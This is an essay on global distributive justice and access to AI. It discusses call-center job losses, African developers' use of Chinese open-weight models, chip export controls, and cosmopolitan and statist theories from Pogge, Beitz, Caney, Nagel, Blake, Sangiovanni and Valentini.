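AI built abroad can help a pupil in Sierra Leone or replace a call-center agent in Manila. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that the number of call-center workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight.

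The decline in call-center employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-center employment used to rise and fall with other office work, but since ChatGPT appeared, it has stalled or declined while other white-collar work has kept growing. AI is a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't prove it.

About half of the workers in these countries who change jobs stay in customer service, sales or office work, and they usually take a pay cut. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, which pay 7% to 13% more at the median.

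The Philippines seems to be an exception. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country's contact-center and business-process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employs 1.68 million. These figures come from the industry's own association and cover more than call centers, so they may not contradict Revelio's. Call centers could also shrink worldwide while the remaining work moves to cheaper countries. J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the article, adds that industry totals can't isolate AI's effect, because hiring might have been even stronger without it.

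AI can also make these workers more valuable. Punongbayan cites research in which AI assistance helped staff solve 15% more customer problems per hour, with less experienced staff benefiting most. Translation may help too. Fortune reports a finding that an early AI feature for translating eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%, and quotes the economist Emma Harrington suggesting that something similar could now be happening with labor.

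The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It also estimates that AI could make people meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). These are estimates of exposure, not counts of people who have lost jobs or had raises.

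Although 4.5% is a small share, the most exposed jobs in lower-income countries are disproportionately entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a route into decent work, according to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs. Few of these workers are likely to be extremely poor, because extremely poor people mostly live in the countryside and have little schooling, but some of the workers probably support extremely poor relatives.

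An export control on AI could easily harm call-center workers instead of protecting them. An American bank can replace its agents in Manila with a chatbot regardless of what the Philippines is allowed to import. If the United States kept its best models from Philippine companies, the agents would still face competition from the chatbot, and they would lose a tool that could have made them 15% faster. A worldwide cap on training, by contrast, would slow the improvement of chatbots everywhere. That might preserve some of these jobs for longer, although companies could still use today's chatbots.

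### Chinese open-weight models and African developers

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own computers without paying a fee for each use. Most leading American companies keep their weights private, while Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many of theirs. Restrictions aimed at China could therefore hurt countries they weren't meant to target. If Chinese companies can't get enough chips, they may publish fewer models, or worse ones, and an African developer who relies on those models would have to find alternatives.

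In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. Developers have published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Google's models come second with 83,000. Both figures are global counts of models, so they don't measure how many Africans use Qwen or how much money it saves them.

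In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but chose Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read well. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing what China offers but might choose differently if American companies offered something competitive.

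That makes the harm from a China-focused restriction look smaller, at least for Sunflower's users. A developer who can move from Qwen to Gemma without higher training costs doesn't need Alibaba in particular. New chip controls also wouldn't erase the Qwen models that people have already downloaded. The loss would come later, as the available models fell behind or failed to cover new uses. Chip shortages may even have pushed Chinese companies to make models that run on less hardware, which would suit African developers.

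But the Ugandan example is a single case, and the substitute exists because Google decided to publish it. If Chinese companies stopped releasing strong models, American companies might feel less pressure to publish theirs, or might charge more for the ones they keep on their own servers. Someone running a small health app in Kampala could then face higher costs because of a rule about chips in Shenzhen. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to track which models African developers use and what they pay, before and after the supply of Chinese models changes.

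### Protection from harm, and dependence

Some restrictions might benefit poor countries by keeping dangerous AI out of circulation. Poor countries may have few security experts who can restore a hospital's computers after an attack, and few health agencies that can respond to an outbreak, so the same attack could do much more lasting damage there than in a rich country. A fragile government might also struggle to answer a flood of AI-written rumours in a dozen languages, particularly if the social media company's moderators read only two of them. On this argument, a rich country that feels ready for a powerful new model shouldn't assume that other countries are ready too.

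The argument seems right about government capacity. If half of the extreme poor will soon live in fragile African states, many of them will depend on governments that already struggle to provide basic services. The argument is weaker on how much AI has harmed these places, because it relies more on general facts about weak institutions than on counts of attacks. The size of the danger is also unclear, since a clinic with paper records has no network to break into, but a country that relies on mobile money could be badly exposed.

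The argument also supports some restrictions much better than others. A cap on training, or strong safeguards before a model's release, could reduce the number of dangerous models that anyone can misuse. An export control based on the buyer's country wouldn't, because a criminal in Amsterdam could still use the model against a hospital in Kampala. The hospital's staff, meanwhile, might be unable to use it to find the flaws in their software first.

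Critics reply that such protection entrenches dependence. If Ugandan engineers can't work with the most capable models, Uganda will have to buy its defences from foreign companies. Each year without practice would also leave Uganda with fewer people able to take over the work, so a restriction introduced because the country lacked expertise could help to prolong the shortage.

Restricting access to an AI model may make a country safer this year but more dependent on foreign companies in ten years. How these effects balance will depend a lot on how long the restriction lasts and what help comes with it. If it lasted two years and hospitals in Kampala received the same defensive tools as hospitals in Ohio, dependence would have little time to develop. If it were permanent and came with no such help, the hospitals in Kampala would have to rely on whatever protection foreign companies were willing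 to sell them.

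## Cosmopolitanism: individuals as the final units

Cosmopolitans believe that every individual has equal moral standing and that principles of justice apply across borders. When a hospital in Kampala has to buy its protection from foreign companies, that may be a problem for Uganda as a state, for the hospital's patients, or for both, and cosmopolitans would consider the patients first.

### Pogge's three elements

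The philosopher Thomas Pogge identified three elements common to the different versions of cosmopolitanism (Mikalsen 2019). The first is normative individualism, which means that human beings are the final units of concern. The second is universality, which means that every living person has this status equally. The third is generality, which means that each person is a unit of concern for everyone, not only for compatriots.

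Equal treatment of countries shows little about what happens to the people in them. An official who defended the Diffusion Rule by saying that it treated every country outside the favoured 18 alike would therefore leave out individualism. Counting only the citizens of allied countries would violate universality, and saying that the farmer near Kitale is purely the Kenyan government's concern would violate generality.

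In *Cosmopolitanism*, Pogge later splits universality into two requirements: everyone must be counted, and counted in the same way, whoever they are. Economists call the second the anonymity condition. All the rules for individuals in the example of L and S met it, so the totals didn't depend on which country's poor people lost a dollar.

None of this requires a world government. Pogge separates moral cosmopolitanism, which provides a standard for judging institutions, from legal cosmopolitanism, which recommends a world state. Someone who accepts the standard still has to ask how a world state would work in practice. If it would probably end in despotism or civil war, as the philosopher John Rawls feared, then concern for individuals is a reason to oppose it. Pogge's own preference, in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992), is to spread authority over several levels of government, from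 the local to the global. (The two kinds of cosmopolitanism do tend to keep company. *Moral Cosmopolitanism* notes that arguments for the moral view usually come with heavy criticism of state sovereignty.)

Pogge also accepts that a government may favour its own citizens in some of what it does. He calls the demand for equal treatment in everything a non-starter, because people need room to favour their friends and families, and states need room to favour their members. He demands full impartiality only when people design or run shared institutions. A mother may put her own children first at home, but as a citizen she shouldn't judge school policy by how it affects them.

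Export controls are hard to place on either side of this line. A subsidy for data centers in Ohio looks like a government favouring its own people, but a licensing system that decides who in the world may buy the best processors looks more like a shared institution, even though one government wrote it. In a related objection, Steinhoff argues in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'* that Pogge's definition fits the position Pogge rejects, not the one he defends. If he is right, generality needs a narrower wording, and the US government could accept that narrower version while still putting Americans first in much of its policy.

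### Beitz's argument from global cooperation

The best-known argument for applying principles of justice to the whole world began as a criticism of Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society's main institutions from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that keeps them from knowing how rich, talented or well placed they will be. He thought they would accept, among other principles, the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He applied it only within a single society and proposed much less demanding principles for relations between societies.

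Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that Rawls's own reasoning leads further. The argument, as Caney (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism and Justice*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) present it, goes roughly like this:

1. Principles of justice apply to a society's basic structure, the main institutions that share out the benefits of cooperation, because these institutions have such a large effect on people's lives.
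2. Rawls could treat each society separately only because he assumed that societies were more or less self-contained.
3. They are not. Trade, investment and international institutions now form a global scheme of cooperation.
4. National borders therefore don't mark where cooperation ends, so the people in the original position can't assume that they all belong to one country. The veil of ignorance has to hide their citizenship too.
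5. People who might turn out to be anyone on earth have the same reasons to choose the difference principle as people who might turn out to be anyone in their own society.

Beitz concludes that global institutions should do as much as they can for the worst-off people in the world. A permanent system of chip licences would be part of those institutions, so a defender would have to justify it first to someone like a villager in Malawi, and only much later to an investor in Nairobi. Since chip controls barely affect the extreme poor directly, Beitz's principle might permit controls that considerably disadvantage latecomer states.

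The philosopher Brian Barry attacked the third step. People who trade freely presumably both gain, he wrote, but trading does not by itself create duties of fair play. The Beaker Folk of prehistoric Europe exchanged pottery and weapons with other groups, and nobody thinks of them all as one cooperative enterprise. Nor did the spice trade unite East and West. (Barry wasn't against the idea of a global original position as such. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge includes him among the philosophers who had entertained it.)

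Barry seems right that buying pepper from someone doesn't give them a claim to an equal share of one's wealth. But he was writing about voluntary trade, and an export control is a legal restriction backed by penalties. A defender of Beitz can also reply that ancient Athens could be unjust to its slaves even though they didn't cooperate willingly and many gained nothing from the arrangement. On this view, questions of justice arise whenever institutions produce benefits and burdens that wouldn't otherwise exist, as the licensing of AI chips does. It is less clear whether this is enough to support a principle as demanding as Rawls's, and statists deny that it is.

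Caney worries instead that Beitz needs some threshold of trade. Beitz admits that the difference principle wouldn't apply if one country just swapped a few apples for another's pears. But nobody has said how much trade would make it apply, or which principle applies below that level.

If duties of justice depend on how closely two economies are connected, then, oddly, a government could reduce what it owes people by cutting them off. A country under a complete embargo on chips, models and everything else would eventually have weaker claims than a country under a mild one. Beitz could answer that the embargo is itself an act within the shared scheme, but that answer would sound weak after forty years without contact.

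### Caney's argument from common humanity

Caney avoids the problem by dropping the idea that justice depends on shared institutions. If institutions matter because of their effect on people's interests, he argues, then those interests should matter whether or not an institution connects the people concerned. His own argument has two premises:

1. Nobody is responsible for their nationality.
2. It is wrong for people to face worse opportunities because of something for which they are not responsible.

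Cosmopolitans hold that it is wrong for people to face worse opportunities because of their nationality. Caney extends this to membership in economic schemes, since being born into a rich trading network is as much a matter of luck as being born Swedish.

The philosopher David Miller objects that we often rightly treat people differently because of things they didn't choose, as when a disabled person gets extra help. Caney replies that his own premise is about worse opportunities, not different treatment. The extra help is meant to keep the disability from worsening the person's opportunities, so it fits the premise well.

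The second premise is still a strong claim. Nobody chooses to be born with a talent for mathematics, so anyone who thinks talented people may fairly earn more has to reject it. Caney offers them another version. Need, talent, hard work and unpleasant jobs such as cleaning sewers are all at least plausible reasons for giving someone more. Being Swedish isn't one, and it doesn't go along with any of the others. Nationalists will say that shared nationality is a reason of its own, but this version at least requires them to explain why.

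Caney tests his view by imagining a poor island that a rich society can see through telescopes across a dangerous strait. The two societies have never traded or otherwise affected each other, but the rich one could end the islanders' poverty at reasonable cost. Caney thinks it has a duty of justice to do so.

Most people would probably agree that the rich society should help, but it is less obvious that they would call this justice or that they have equality in mind. If the islanders were comfortable but half as rich as the people watching them, many would hesitate to say that anyone owed the islanders anything. So the example is better evidence for duties to people in other societies than for a principle of equality that applies across societies.

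For AI, Caney's view matters most for people who are hardly part of the AI economy. A villager in Malawi counts even if she sells nothing to a chip company. Economic ties still matter to Caney because they make it easier to help people and because they bring in the duty not to take part in unjust institutions, which most of us think weightier than the duty to help. A Kenyan who loses a working app because of an unjust American order may therefore have a stronger complaint than one who never had the app, even if both end up in the same position.

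### Gabriel and Kasirzadeh on who should benefit from technology

Beitz and Caney wrote about economic justice in general. In July 2026, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* applied similar reasoning to advanced technology, including AI. It begins with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to help their business. In 1959, the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

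Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone, including people who did not directly help develop advanced technologies, has a claim to benefit materially from them. The claim covers technologies that could both transform life and do enormous good. They expect AI to be such a technology but allow that it might not be. They give five arguments for the claim and treat none as decisive on its own.

The first argument starts from human rights. If people need a technology for health, education or another basic right, they have a claim to it. The argument is strong where people lack essentials, but the claim ends once everyone's rights are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that many ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for meeting these rights.

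Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such upper limit. In its modest form, it holds that we should do something extraordinarily good if we can do it with little sacrifice. Critics can point out that advanced AI is very expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains. For access, a simpler reply is that producing one more answer with a finished model costs very little.

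Their third argument is close to Caney's. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country, and has done nothing to deserve it. People who accept that this is unfair may still doubt that unfairness alone obliges anyone to act. They may also wonder why the remedy should be technology rather than money. The answer is partly that access to technology shapes so much else in a person's life, and partly that large transfers of money aren't happening.

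The fourth argument is that AI companies draw on knowledge that people built up over thousands of years, and on the present work of miners, teachers and many others, so they should give something back. This argument has trouble covering everyone, because young children and the inhabitants of remote islands may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace contributions in such detail, so in practice it is best to make sure everyone benefits. That is a sensible way to run a scheme, but it doesn't show that the islanders have a claim of their own.

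The last argument, like Beitz's, concerns the world economy. Its rules are coercive, and some are unjust, such as trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries. Those who gain from the system, or have the power to improve it, should help correct these injustices, and technology is a powerful way to do so.

The resulting claim is one that other considerations can outweigh. It doesn't say how much each person should get, beyond "something significant". Inventors may receive more than others, but they may not keep all the benefits for themselves. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in what counts as sharing AI fairly, though the argument would also place heavy demands on the company.)

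### Access to services without an industry

Suppose that Washington brought back the Diffusion Rule but guaranteed everyone in Kenya the use of frontier models at a low price.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim wouldn't rule this out. They describe it as largely "mechanism agnostic", meaning that it leaves open how the benefit should reach people. Free products, subsidies, ordinary markets and a share of the profits could all deliver it. They also accept that some dangerous knowledge may need to stay restricted, in which case developers can provide useful tools and services instead. So a Kenyan investor can ask that her losses be counted alongside everyone else's gains and losses, but she has no special right to receive her benefit through a data center.

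The guarantee would have to work in practice in Kitale, however, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mean benefits that a person can actually enjoy. A cheap subscription doesn't help a farmer whose phone can't run the app or whose language the model handles badly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also want more investment in AI infrastructure in different parts of the world, and applications developed with people whom markets have served poorly. A rule that kept processors out of Kenya could hinder both. So although the claim is in principle neutral about how the benefit is delivered, the best way to deliver it might require some of the industry that the rule blocks.

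Their five arguments also lead to different conclusions about the guarantee. Getting clinics and schools the tools they need may be enough if the concern is human rights, but it may not be if the concern is unequal life chances, because a Kenyan industry might have done more to close the gap between Kenyans and Americans. If the rule exists partly to protect American companies from competition, it could be one of the unjust trade rules in the fifth argument, and the guarantee would then be compensation for an ongoing injustice.

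It also matters whether the guarantee is a favour. Course notes from Pomona College explain Barry's distinction between helping poor countries out of humanity and giving them what justice requires. A donor who gives out of humanity may attach conditions. Nobody may attach conditions to money that already belongs to someone else, even if the owner will waste it. By the same reasoning, if Kenyans have a claim of justice to benefit from AI, Washington couldn't make their access depend on how Kenya votes at the United Nations. (Barry thought of the money as belonging to poor countries. A cosmopolitan would want to know whether any of it reached the people who live there.)

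Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a right to benefit from a technology and a right to a say in how it is governed. They think the case for the second right is probably sound too, but they don't argue for it. A Kenyan who received everything in the guarantee could therefore still complain that she had no say in how the technology was governed.

### States as useful proxies

The farmer near Kitale can't sign a treaty, license a data center or run a power line to her village, but governments can. Export officials also can't assess every Kenyan individually. It may therefore seem that fairness has to be between states, because only they can negotiate the terms and deliver the results.

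One party can sign for something that is meant for another. For example, a head teacher may sign for a grant that a school receives for each pupil. If the head spends the money on a car, the pupils have a complaint, even though the school received the full grant. Similarly, a state can be a useful proxy for its residents, because dealing with it is usually the best way to reach them. Pogge allows for this when he says that nations and states may be units of concern indirectly, because of their members.

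The two views differ when a state distributes its chips badly. Suppose a government gives its whole allowance to the president's cousin. Someone who treats states as the final units may have no further complaint about the export rule, as long as every state got the same terms. A cosmopolitan would look for another way to reach the population, perhaps through universities or a foreign company that serves the public directly. Caney asks why people should be worse off because of an elite's decision that they disagreed with, and the question applies here too.

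Caney also suggests a division of labour. People could have the same entitlements everywhere, while each state has a special duty to protect those of its own citizens, on top of a general duty towards everyone. The Kenyan government would then have primary responsibility for the farmer's access, even though she would matter just as much to everyone else.

### One emissions cap for individuals everywhere

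Climate policy offers a worked example of starting with individuals and ending with targets for states. Before the Copenhagen climate talks of December 2009, developing countries expected rich ones to make most of the cuts in emissions. Rich countries replied that nearly all future growth in emissions would come from the developing world. Chakravarty, Chikkatur and colleagues, in *Sharing Global CO2 Emission Reductions among One Billion High Emitters* (2009), proposed a way around this that gives responsibility to high-emitting people wherever they live. Their method has four steps:

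1. Use each country's income distribution to estimate how its emissions from fossil fuels divide among its citizens.
2. Put the estimates for all countries together to get a distribution for the whole world.
3. Choose a global target, and find the cap on individual emissions that would meet it if everyone above the cap came down to it.
4. Add up the amounts by which each country's citizens exceed the cap. The sum is the cut that the country has to make.

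In symbols, the cut for country c is

R_c = Σ max(0, e_i − k)

where e_i is the emissions of person i, k is the cap, and the sum runs over everyone in the country. People below the cap add nothing.

Two invented countries have four people each. In the first, three people emit 1 tonne a year and one emits 17, for a total of 20. In the second, they emit 8, 8, 10 and 14, for a total of 40. To cut the world's emissions from 60 tonnes to 53, each person's emissions must be capped at 12. The first country must then cut 5 tonnes and the second only 2, although average emissions in the first are half as high. Comparing national averages would not show the person who emits 17.

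In the real calculation, Chakravarty and colleagues considered cutting 13 billion tonnes from the emissions projected for 2030. The cut would fall on 1.13 billion high emitters, at an average of about 11.5 tonnes each. These people were split roughly equally among the United States, the other members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), China, and the rest of the world. The researchers also tried adding a floor to protect the world's lowest emitters. Princeton Engineering's *Policy proposal may help allocate carbon emissions responsibility among nations* explains that the cap then has to be somewhat lower, so high emitters have to cut slightly more. The researchers concluded that reducing extreme poverty and limiting climate change are largely separate problems.

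*A Human Development Framework for CO2 Reductions* suggests a rule that starts with countries rather than individuals, under which a developing country would face no limit on its emissions until it reaches a certain level of human development. That exemption would also cover a millionaire with three cars in a poor country, although it is meant for his poor neighbours.

The individual method depends on good estimates, though. Grubler and Pachauri (2009) object that it holds the world's income distribution constant over time and assumes that emissions rise with income in the same way in every country. But a well-paid engineer in a country that runs on coal will probably emit more than one with the same salary in a country that runs on hydropower. The resulting national targets could be unfair to some countries even if the principle behind them is fair.

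Still, the method answers the objection about states, because governments would negotiate the global target and receive the national ones. Individuals would not have to sign anything, even though each national target would be calculated from data about them.

It would be much harder to do the same for AI. Access to AI calls for a minimum of useful service for everyone, rather than a cap like the one on emissions. A national target could be the total amount by which a country's people fall below that minimum, but AI has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it comes from. An hour with a chatbot may be worth a lot to a pupil preparing for an exam and nothing to someone who can't read.

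Adding up the shortfalls also doesn't show who should remedy them. A person with excess emissions can at least cut them, but a Kenyan pupil could lack a good tutor because of an American export rule, a company's prices, or the Kenyan government's failure to bring electricity to her school.

The method fits training worst of all. Nobody trains a frontier model alone, and a few seconds of processor time for each Kenyan wouldn't be enough to train one unless somebody pooled it. Any fair rule for training has to deal with companies, universities and states, even if its purpose is to benefit individuals. The danger also depends on who is using a model and for what, so identical access for everyone might not be the right aim.

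### Whether benefits are enough without self-rule

Suppose someone solved these problems and everyone in Kenya had excellent AI at a fair price. A company in California could still decide what a clinic's chatbot tells patients about contraception, which Kenyan languages it handles well and which questions it refuses to answer. Kenyans might be healthier and richer than ever but have no say over the systems their clinics and schools rely on. Many people would still think something was wrong with this.

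Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention non-domination in support of their claim, since widespread access to advanced technology may help stop some parties from unjustly imposing their will on others. It might, but access is weak protection when the supplier can withdraw it, as happened in June 2026.

Cosmopolitans reply that self-rule is itself an interest of individuals. People want a say in the rules they live under, as well as good results from them. Caney, for example, includes a fair chance to take part in decisions among the things that could justify coercion. Cosmopolitans can therefore count a say over AI, along with health and income, among the things each Kenyan should have, without supposing that Kenya has a separate interest of its own.

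Self-rule therefore depends on more than who owns the servers. If a Kenyan ministry took over the clinic's chatbot and ran it in secret, patients would have no more say than before. Whether a decision is made in Nairobi or San Francisco may make little difference to someone who has no influence over it. The same reasoning applies to minorities, who may have as little control over their own government as over a foreign company.

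But people can only have self-rule together. The farmer can use an app by herself, but her say over AI in Kenya depends on elections, courts and a regulator that foreign companies have to take seriously. This gives a cosmopolitan a reason to protect such institutions, and perhaps enough local expertise for the regulator to understand what it regulates. A restriction that left Kenya without engineers could harm individual Kenyans by weakening their say over AI, even if their incomes never fell.

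Suppose Kenyans held a free and well-informed vote and chose cheap foreign services over an AI industry of their own. A cosmopolitan might still worry about the voters who lost and the children who would grow up with the result, but would have no further complaint on behalf of Kenya itself.

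## Statism: does a restriction create duties of equality to foreigners?

Statism is the view that strong duties of economic equality hold only among people who share a state. Despite the name, most statists agree with cosmopolitans that individuals, rather than states, are the final units of concern, so they wouldn't complain on behalf of Kenya itself either. Blake (2001) argues in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* that a liberal theory can be impartial across the whole world and still demand more equality among compatriots than between people in different countries.

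If the farmer near Kitale can't feed her children, statists and cosmopolitans both think that people in rich countries should help her. If she is comfortable but earns a tenth of what a farmer in Iowa earns, many cosmopolitans would see a possible injustice in that gap, while a statist would see one only if the two farmers lived in the same state. Valentini's *Coercion and (Global) Justice* explains that statists worry only about absolute deprivation abroad, while cosmopolitans worry about relative deprivation too.

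Statists still have to explain why sharing a state matters so much. The reason must be something that states do to their members, or that members do for each other. If an American export rule did the same thing to Kenyans, then by the statist's own reasoning Kenyans would have a claim to more than a minimum.

### Nagel on citizens as authors of the law

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, starts from the double position of citizens, who have to obey the law and also count as its authors. An American who voted against a tax cut still has to live with it, and the government still acts in her name. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, reconstructs the argument in six steps, filling some gaps that Nagel left:

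1. An inequality can be unjust only if some agent is morally responsible for it.
2. When many people produce an inequality through separately permissible acts, it can be unjust only if they form a collective agent that is responsible for it.
3. Only groups with central decision-making and enforcement can form such an agent.
4. A collective agent owes a justification for the effects of its acts only to people who share its responsibility.
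5. People share its responsibility only if it acts in their name, with authority over them.
6. So only people who live under shared coercive institutions acting in their name can demand a justification for the resulting inequalities.

Suppose a programmer in Ohio earns five times as much as the woman who cleans his office. The gap came from thousands of hirings and purchases, none of them wrong, and nobody decided on it. But the American state makes the property and tax laws that allow the gap and expects the cleaner to uphold them, so she can ask it for a justification. No government makes such laws for both the programmer and the farmer near Kitale and expects both to uphold them, so on Nagel's view the much larger gap between those two is not unjust.

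Nagel still accepts that Americans owe Kenyans humanitarian assistance. According to Miklosi, Nagel also recognises some rights that people have before any state exists, and a duty to create institutions that protect them. These duties secure a minimum for everyone but don't require reducing inequalities above it.

Miklosi rejects the first step. If undeserved inequalities are bad in themselves, people who contribute to them across borders have a reason to build institutions that could reduce them, even if nobody is to blame so far. If they aren't bad in themselves, it is hard to see how an agent's responsibility for them could make them bad, since nobody deserves blame for producing something harmless.

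The second half of this dilemma seems too quick. If a father gives one daughter a bicycle and the other a pencil, the second has a complaint, although she would have none if a stranger gave a bicycle to the girl next door. The gap between the presents is the same in both cases, but the first is objectionable because one person created it between two children he ought to treat as equals. Nagel could say something similar about the state and its citizens, though he would then need to explain why a government should treat only its own citizens as equals.

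### Blake on coercion and autonomy

Blake begins with autonomy, which means roughly that people are part authors of their own lives. Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, sets out his argument like this:

1. Coercion violates autonomy, so it is wrong unless something justifies it.
2. Anyone who coerces people therefore owes them a special justification.
3. A state's basic institutions coerce its residents on a massive scale, because they enforce the rules of property, exchange and much else that shapes a life.
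4. The state therefore owes its residents a special justification for the distribution that results, which it doesn't owe to anyone else.
5. That justification succeeds only if the rules meet a more demanding standard of equality among the people they coerce.

The standard that Blake has in mind is close to Rawls's difference principle, applied only within the state.

Foreigners are owed less than fellow citizens, but more than emergency aid. According to Sangiovanni, Blake believes in a general duty to secure a minimal level of autonomous life for every human being. This includes supporting states that can't provide it for their citizens and not undermining democracy where it exists. On his view, a restriction could therefore be unjust if it left a Kenyan girl without adequate schooling, but it would not be unjust just because her tutor, though good, was worse than the ones pupils in Ohio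 have.

The difficult move is from the fourth step to the fifth. Coercion shows who can demand a justification, but not whose interests can count in it. Sangiovanni asks us to imagine someone who threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your car, because he needs it to save ten people from drowning. The threat seems justified by the interests of those ten people, whom nobody has coerced. Similarly, if American tax law coerces Americans, a benefit to Kenyans might in principle help to justify it.

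Sangiovanni also doubts that coercion is necessary. He imagines a just state that loses its police and army in a terrorist attack and can't replace them for several years. Most people keep obeying the law and paying taxes out of solidarity. A group of rich citizens then announces that, since nobody can force them any more, they no longer owe the high taxes that kept the society fairly equal. Few people would find this convincing. Blake replies that a subtler threat remains, exclusion from the protection of the law. Sangiovanni answers that we can imagine the society without that threat too, and the rich group's argument is still no more convincing.

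### Sangiovanni on giving a fair return

The rich citizens in that example still depend on everyone else. Courts, contracts and a stable currency work only because millions of people comply with the rules, and without them nobody could get rich or stay rich. Sangiovanni's own theory, from 2007, builds on this dependence. *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* (2016) gives the steps:

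1. Duties of economic justice depend on how people actually relate to one another.
2. The relation that creates duties of equality is reciprocity in providing basic collective goods, the ones people need to form and follow a plan of life.
3. So duties of equality reach as far as this reciprocity does.
4. It exists only within states.
5. So people in different states owe each other less than fellow citizens do.

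The contributions can be modest. Even in a minimal state with only courts, police and an army, the wealthy rely on the compliance of the poor and owe them a fair return for it. The return does not rise with the size of the contribution, so a disabled woman who obeys the law and pays what tax she can has the same claim to equality as anyone else.

Sangiovanni allows for duties of intermediate strength. The European Union has shared institutions, so its members owe one another more than they owe outsiders, though not full equality. Shared institutions are much weaker at the global level. In his view, they couldn't sustain a market or a legal system on their own and rely on states to do nearly everything.

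*Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* accepts the principle but disputes the fourth step. It describes Alan, who lives in a rich country and owns a mine in a poor one, and Bernardo, who works in the mine for low wages. The taxes on Alan's profits help pay for his country's institutions, so Bernardo contributes to goods that Alan and his neighbours enjoy. Such cases are common, since foreigners own an estimated half of Africa's manufacturing capital. An AI company that pays people in Nairobi to label its training data would be in a similar position to Alan.

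The argument has some force, but Alan's neighbours contribute by upholding the laws that protect his property at home, whereas Bernardo sells him labour. If every such sale created duties of equality, a Kenyan flower grower would be entitled to an equal share of the wealth of any country where her roses are sold. A duty to pay Bernardo decently and not to profit from the weakness of his government seems easier to defend. Such a duty goes beyond humanitarian aid, and a statist could accept it.

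### A refusal to sell

India wanted an American supercomputer in the 1980s. According to The Cairo Review, by 1987 the Reagan administration had spent years debating whether to allow the sale, because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray. If it had refused, India would have gone without a machine it wanted, but it's unclear whether the United States would have coerced anybody.

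Blake's answer depends on what the United States owed India. Sangiovanni discusses a rich state that will keep trading with a poorer one only if it can use the poorer state's military bases. On Blake's view, this is coercion only if the rich state already had a moral duty to trade. Refusing to sell India a Cray supercomputer would therefore be coercion only if India had a right to buy one. Blake thinks foreigners have a right to the conditions of a minimally autonomous life, and those conditions rarely include a supercomputer. By the same reasoning, most chip controls would not count as coercion.

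On this definition, much domestic law wouldn't be coercive either. A murderer has no right to stay out of prison, so a just state doesn't coerce him by locking him up. Nor does a just tax law coerce anyone. Blake could then no longer use coercion to explain why fellow citizens owe each other equality. Sangiovanni points out that, absurdly, only states with unjust laws would have to aim at equality.

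Valentini avoids this by comparing what people can do with what they could have done without the interference, whether or not they had a right to do it. On her definition, an agent coerces someone by foreseeably and avoidably placing a non-trivial limit on their freedom, even without a threat. Eating the last biscuit in the tea room is too trivial to count. American and European farm subsidies are coercive because they leave farmers in poor countries no choice but to sell too cheaply, although nobody has threatened those farmers.

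Chip controls look different under this definition because the United States government doesn't make the chips. A private company wants to sell processors, a company in Nairobi wants to buy them, and the government threatens the seller with penalties if the sale goes ahead, so the phrase "declining to trade" is misleading. The rule coerces the American seller in the ordinary sense of a command backed by a threat. It also coerces the Kenyan buyer in Valentini's sense, because the buyer would have had the processors without the government's interference. If the seller had refused the order for its own commercial reasons, there would have been no outside interference.

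But the more broadly coercion is defined, the less follows from calling a restriction coercive. Valentini says that a chief executive who dismisses half the staff to save a failing firm coerces them but may be fully justified. Coercion in her sense requires a justification. A government might have a good one if it could show that its chip controls were necessary to prevent serious attacks and exempted small purchases by universities.

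The order of June 2026 also covered foreigners living in the United States, and statists have to treat them differently from people abroad. A Kenyan engineer in Ohio obeys American law and pays American taxes, so Sangiovanni's principle gives him a claim to equality with his neighbours. Blake's does too, because the engineer lives under the same coercive laws as they do. (Nagel's view is harder to apply, because it is doubtful at best that a foreigner without a vote counts as an author of the law.) The engineer's sister in Nairobi lost access to the same models on the same evening, but her complaint is much weaker on these views.

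### From dependence to coercion

An essay in the Cairo Review applies Valentini's theory to American chip controls and reaches a harsher conclusion. It argues that "silicon borders" are coercive because powerful actors alone decide who gets AI infrastructure, and that such borders fail to treat all people with equal respect when their effects are severe enough.

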